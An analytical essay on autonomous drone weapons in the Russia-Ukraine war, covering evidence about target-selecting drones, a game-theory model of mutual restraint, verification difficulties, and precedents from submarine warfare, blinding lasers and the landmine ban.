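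The investigators found no antennas on the drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. But a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, so this is not enough to show that software chose the target. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted Nvidia computer, whose memory contained pictures of the terrain and, according to Ukrainian officials, code for recognising and attacking objects such as propane tanks.

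Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its products. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the report, and no independent expert has published an analysis of the code. There is good evidence that Russia is testing drones that select targets, but weaker evidence that software had selected a target before this drone hit the wall.

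The deaths are also hard to blame on the machine. Air-defence officials in the city say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. If so, the worst decision was a person's choice to attack a petrol station. If a pilot had then selected the tank manually, the attack would have been under full human control but no more lawful.

Under the September characterisation, Russia could even argue that the drone was not an autonomous weapon, because its personnel had chosen a specific target, the petrol station, and left only the point of impact to the software. Someone who regards each tank at the station as a separate target would conclude that the drone was an autonomous weapon.

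Most evidence about Ukraine's own systems comes from the people who built or ordered them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea for several months, without civilian casualties (La Nación, *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*).

In June 2026, reports emerged that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024 that killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the event as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy, the defence-industry figure behind the claim, told the original reporters that the drones had no link and sent no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed" (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*).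 If the account is accurate, the drones met none of the definitions of human control in this debate, except possibly those that only require limits on area and target to be set before launch.

Reports of drone swarms should be read with similar care. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a 2025 account of three drones that decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position. If a person chose the position, letting software time the attack does not mean that the software chose the target.

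### What Kyiv and Moscow want from new rules

Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons at the November 2026 Review Conference, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia, which considers existing law sufficient, objected there to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the two-year mandate that the conference adopted contains neither "negotiate" nor "prohibitions and restrictions".

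Ukraine can support a protocol without having decided which of its own weapons it would give up. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that, as of March 2025, Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and its forces used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. A government can test autonomous drones and still sincerely back limits on them, because it may prefer that both sides hold back but refuse to do so alone.

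### Restraint as a two-player game

The competition argument can be written as a simple game in which two armies each decide whether to keep a rule that a person must choose every target. An army does best (4) if it drops the rule while the enemy keeps it, because only its drones get through the jamming. It does worst (1) in the opposite case. Each army gets 3 if both keep the rule and 2 if both drop it, because then neither gains an edge and both suffer more mistakes. These numbers, and the adjustments in the last two columns, are invented.

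| Own army | Enemy | Basic game | Control is worth 1.5 to its user | Allies charge 1.5 for breaking the rule first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | Keeps it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drops the rule | Keeps it | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Keeps the rule | Drops it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drops the rule | Drops it | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which an army does better by dropping the rule whatever the enemy does. Dropping it raises the army's payoff from 3 to 4 if the enemy keeps the rule, and from 1 to 2 if the enemy drops it. Both armies therefore drop the rule and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

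Facing the same choice repeatedly can give both armies a reason to keep the rule, if breaches are discovered. Suppose the armies choose again every month, each plans a year ahead, and each will drop the rule for good once it discovers that the other has done so. If both keep the rule, each expects 12 × 3 = 36. An army that secretly drops it and is found out after k months gets 4k + 2(12 − k) = 24 + 2k. This exceeds 36 only if k is more than six, so an army gains from breaking the rule only if it can hide the breach for more than half the year.

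This reasoning assumes that both armies would rather keep the rule together than drop it together. Russia's resistance to any prohibition may mean that it would prefer both to drop it. If so, the threat of losing mutual restraint would not deter Russia from breaking the rule, however quickly Ukraine noticed.

### If control helps the army that keeps it

The incentives change if an army that drops the rule loses something besides the enemy's cooperation. The fourth column of the table shows the army's score with 1.5 deducted for dropping the rule. Keeping the rule is then better whether the enemy keeps it (3 against 2.5) or drops it (1 against 0.5), so the army has reason to keep it without a treaty or inspectors.

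Control probably has some military value. The expert quoted by UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and threaten friendly forces or civilians. A commander may also need to spare one bridge because troops must cross it the next day, and a drone given only a general profile of a bridge could not tell it from the others. Kostiuk and colleagues found that current forces put reliability, speed and cost ahead of full automation.

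But removing the operator has military value too. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot after launch lets pilots leave sooner. It also lets a small army launch more drones than it has pilots for.

An army gains most from controlling its weapons near its own troops and least deep in enemy territory, where a mistaken strike will not kill anyone on its side. No Russian soldiers were at risk at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Self-interest therefore gives the weakest protection to enemy civilians far from the front, whom a standard of human control is largely meant to protect. A self-interested army may also keep only the kind of control it finds useful, such as a reliable boundary around the search area, without having a person judge each target.

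### Allies and suppliers

Allies could also punish the army that breaks the rule first but excuse one that merely follows, as in the last column of the table. An army then does better to keep the rule if the enemy keeps it (3 against 2.5) and to drop it if the enemy has dropped it (2 against 1), so mutual restraint and mutual abandonment are both stable. Because each army's choice depends on what it believes about the other, a false rumour of a breach could be enough to end restraint on both sides.

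Outsiders have much more influence over Ukraine than over Russia. American companies provide both the Hornet and Starlink. If suppliers punished only Ukraine for breaking the rule, Ukraine would follow it while Russia dropped it. That would be the worst result for Ukraine, and its allies would soon feel pressure to relent. The American government also opposes binding rules, and its June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to stop suppliers from disabling military AI, so it seems unlikely to require Kyiv to follow the rule.

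Export controls, the obvious way to restrain Russia, can raise the price of the computers in its drones and slow deliveries, but they would hardly stop an army that needs one small civilian computer per drone. The modules found in the drones cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that resellers stock them widely and that Nvidia says it cannot track each one. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module, made in March 2025, in a new Russian cruise missile, although Western export restrictions were already in force.

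### What an inspector could check

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a human to choose the target. In terminal guidance, the software attacks an object after a pilot has marked it. A programmer can change the software to attack any object that its classifier, the part that recognises categories, scores above some threshold. The drone looks the same after the change, and the strike may too. An army could show inspectors the old version and load the new one later the same day.

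Wreckage provides limited evidence of whether a person was controlling a drone. A drone with neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable cannot have had a pilot at the end of its flight, though a person may have given it fixed coordinates. An antenna doesn't prove that a pilot was in control, because the drone may not have been using it. Ukraine's evidence about the Molniya drones depended on an unencrypted computer, and Russia can encrypt the computers in the next batch.

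The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each engagement. A computer would turn the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and the army would deposit the code with an international body. If someone later questioned a strike, the army would have to produce a record that matched the code.

This could work for terminal guidance, because the pilot's control station can store the marked image before the link fails. The image would show that a pilot had marked something, but not that the pilot had thought about it or that the drone hit the marked object. The method would also miss any strike that an army never recorded. Armies at war have little reason to hand over such records. Many small workshops also modify drones near the front.

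A treaty could instead limit features that are easier to observe, such as a drone's range or endurance. But the same airframe can carry terminal guidance or software that selects targets, so a limit strict enough to exclude drones that select their own targets would also exclude many drones whose pilots choose every target.

### Submarines, lasers and mines

In 1936 the major naval powers restated a rule that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless weather, nearby land or another ship made the people in them safe. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Germany accepted the rule that November.

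To obey the rule, a submarine had to surface, which made it an easy target for an aircraft or a merchant ship's gun. It also had no room for a freighter's crew. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. German captains still had orders to follow the rule, and the navy falsified the submarine's log, which is a reason for caution about relying on an army's own records. Over the next year, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report and ram submarines, while Germany widened the zones in which it sank ships on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

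The Nuremberg tribunal ruled on these breaches in 1946, when it judged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. It did not hold him guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones and ordering crews not to rescue survivors had violated the 1936 rule. The judges sentenced him to ten years on other grounds. They did not base the sentence on his breaches of submarine law because Britain had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified in writing about his own navy's practice in the Pacific.

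This resembles the last column of the table, because the law excused each side from punishment for breaking the rule once the other had broken it too. The judges could still say exactly which acts had broken the rule, and it remained law.

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted much better. No army is known to have used a laser designed to blind people permanently, and in the month states adopted the ban, the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. Armies gave up little, since soldiers who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can shoot him instead, and they kept lasers that only dazzle. They have therefore had less reason to break this ban than they would have to break a rule on drones.

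The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines held among its members for a quarter of a century, though Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal because each feared a Russian invasion and wanted every available means of slowing one. According to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, chaired by In den Bosch, took place against this background. The mine treaty does not let a state at war leave before the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced a suspension instead, though the treaty has no provision for one. About 160 states remain in the treaty.

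| Rule | Military gain from breaking it | Can others see a breach? | Is the line clear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rule of 1936 | Very large | Usually, from survivors and sunken ships | Yes | Major navies broke it |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Probably, from injuries | Mostly, since it turns on the weapon's purpose | Largely kept |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, but larger for states that fear invasion | Usually, from mines in the ground | Yes | Most members stayed and five left |
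| Human choice of each drone target | Large under heavy jamming | Rarely | Only if a treaty defines it | No agreed rule |

Three precedents cannot prove a general pattern, but military value seems to best explain which rules held and which failed. All three rules were fairly clear, and the clearest still did not protect merchant crews. Both sides could see the sinkings, but this did not protect the crews either, and it gave each side a justification for its next step.

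Breaking a rule that a human must choose each target brings a large military gain, as breaking the submarine rule did, but violations are much harder to see. This supports the critics who expect a strict rule to fail in a major war. It is a weaker objection to a rule for peacetime exports, police forces or small wars without much jamming.

### Bending and breaking

An undefined standard would probably not fail in the same way, because no army would have to renounce "meaningful human control". Each could describe its latest practice as an example of it. Zhluktenko already says that every system now deployed keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. That is a reasonable description of a drone whose pilot marks a truck. Russia could say almost the same of the Molniya, whose operators chose the petrol station, and next year an army could say it of drones whose operators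 chose a district.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why armies find it easier to keep to a simple limit. A ban on all poison gas needs no further agreement, but a rule that allows some gas requires armies to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances. Under a vague rule, the enemy can't tell a small breach from a different interpretation, so it doesn't know when to retaliate. This lengthens k, the time in the repeated game before a breach has consequences, just as poor visibility does.

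One advantage of reinterpreting a standard rather than leaving it is that governments stay in the same talks and keep the same wording, which they may read more strictly after the war. The five states that left the mine ban have given up all its duties, including those they could easily have kept. But they had to announce their decision, defend it in parliament and wait six months, during which neighbours and campaigners could object, whereas a government that reinterprets "meaningful" does not have to tell anyone.

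Governments could also set clear limits that an army would gain little by breaking. For example, they might forbid drones to select people as targets in towns but allow them to search for rocket launchers in a cleared area behind the front. Even in a desperate war, that ban would face less pressure than a rule requiring a person to choose every launcher. The ban would not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose software looked for propane tanks.
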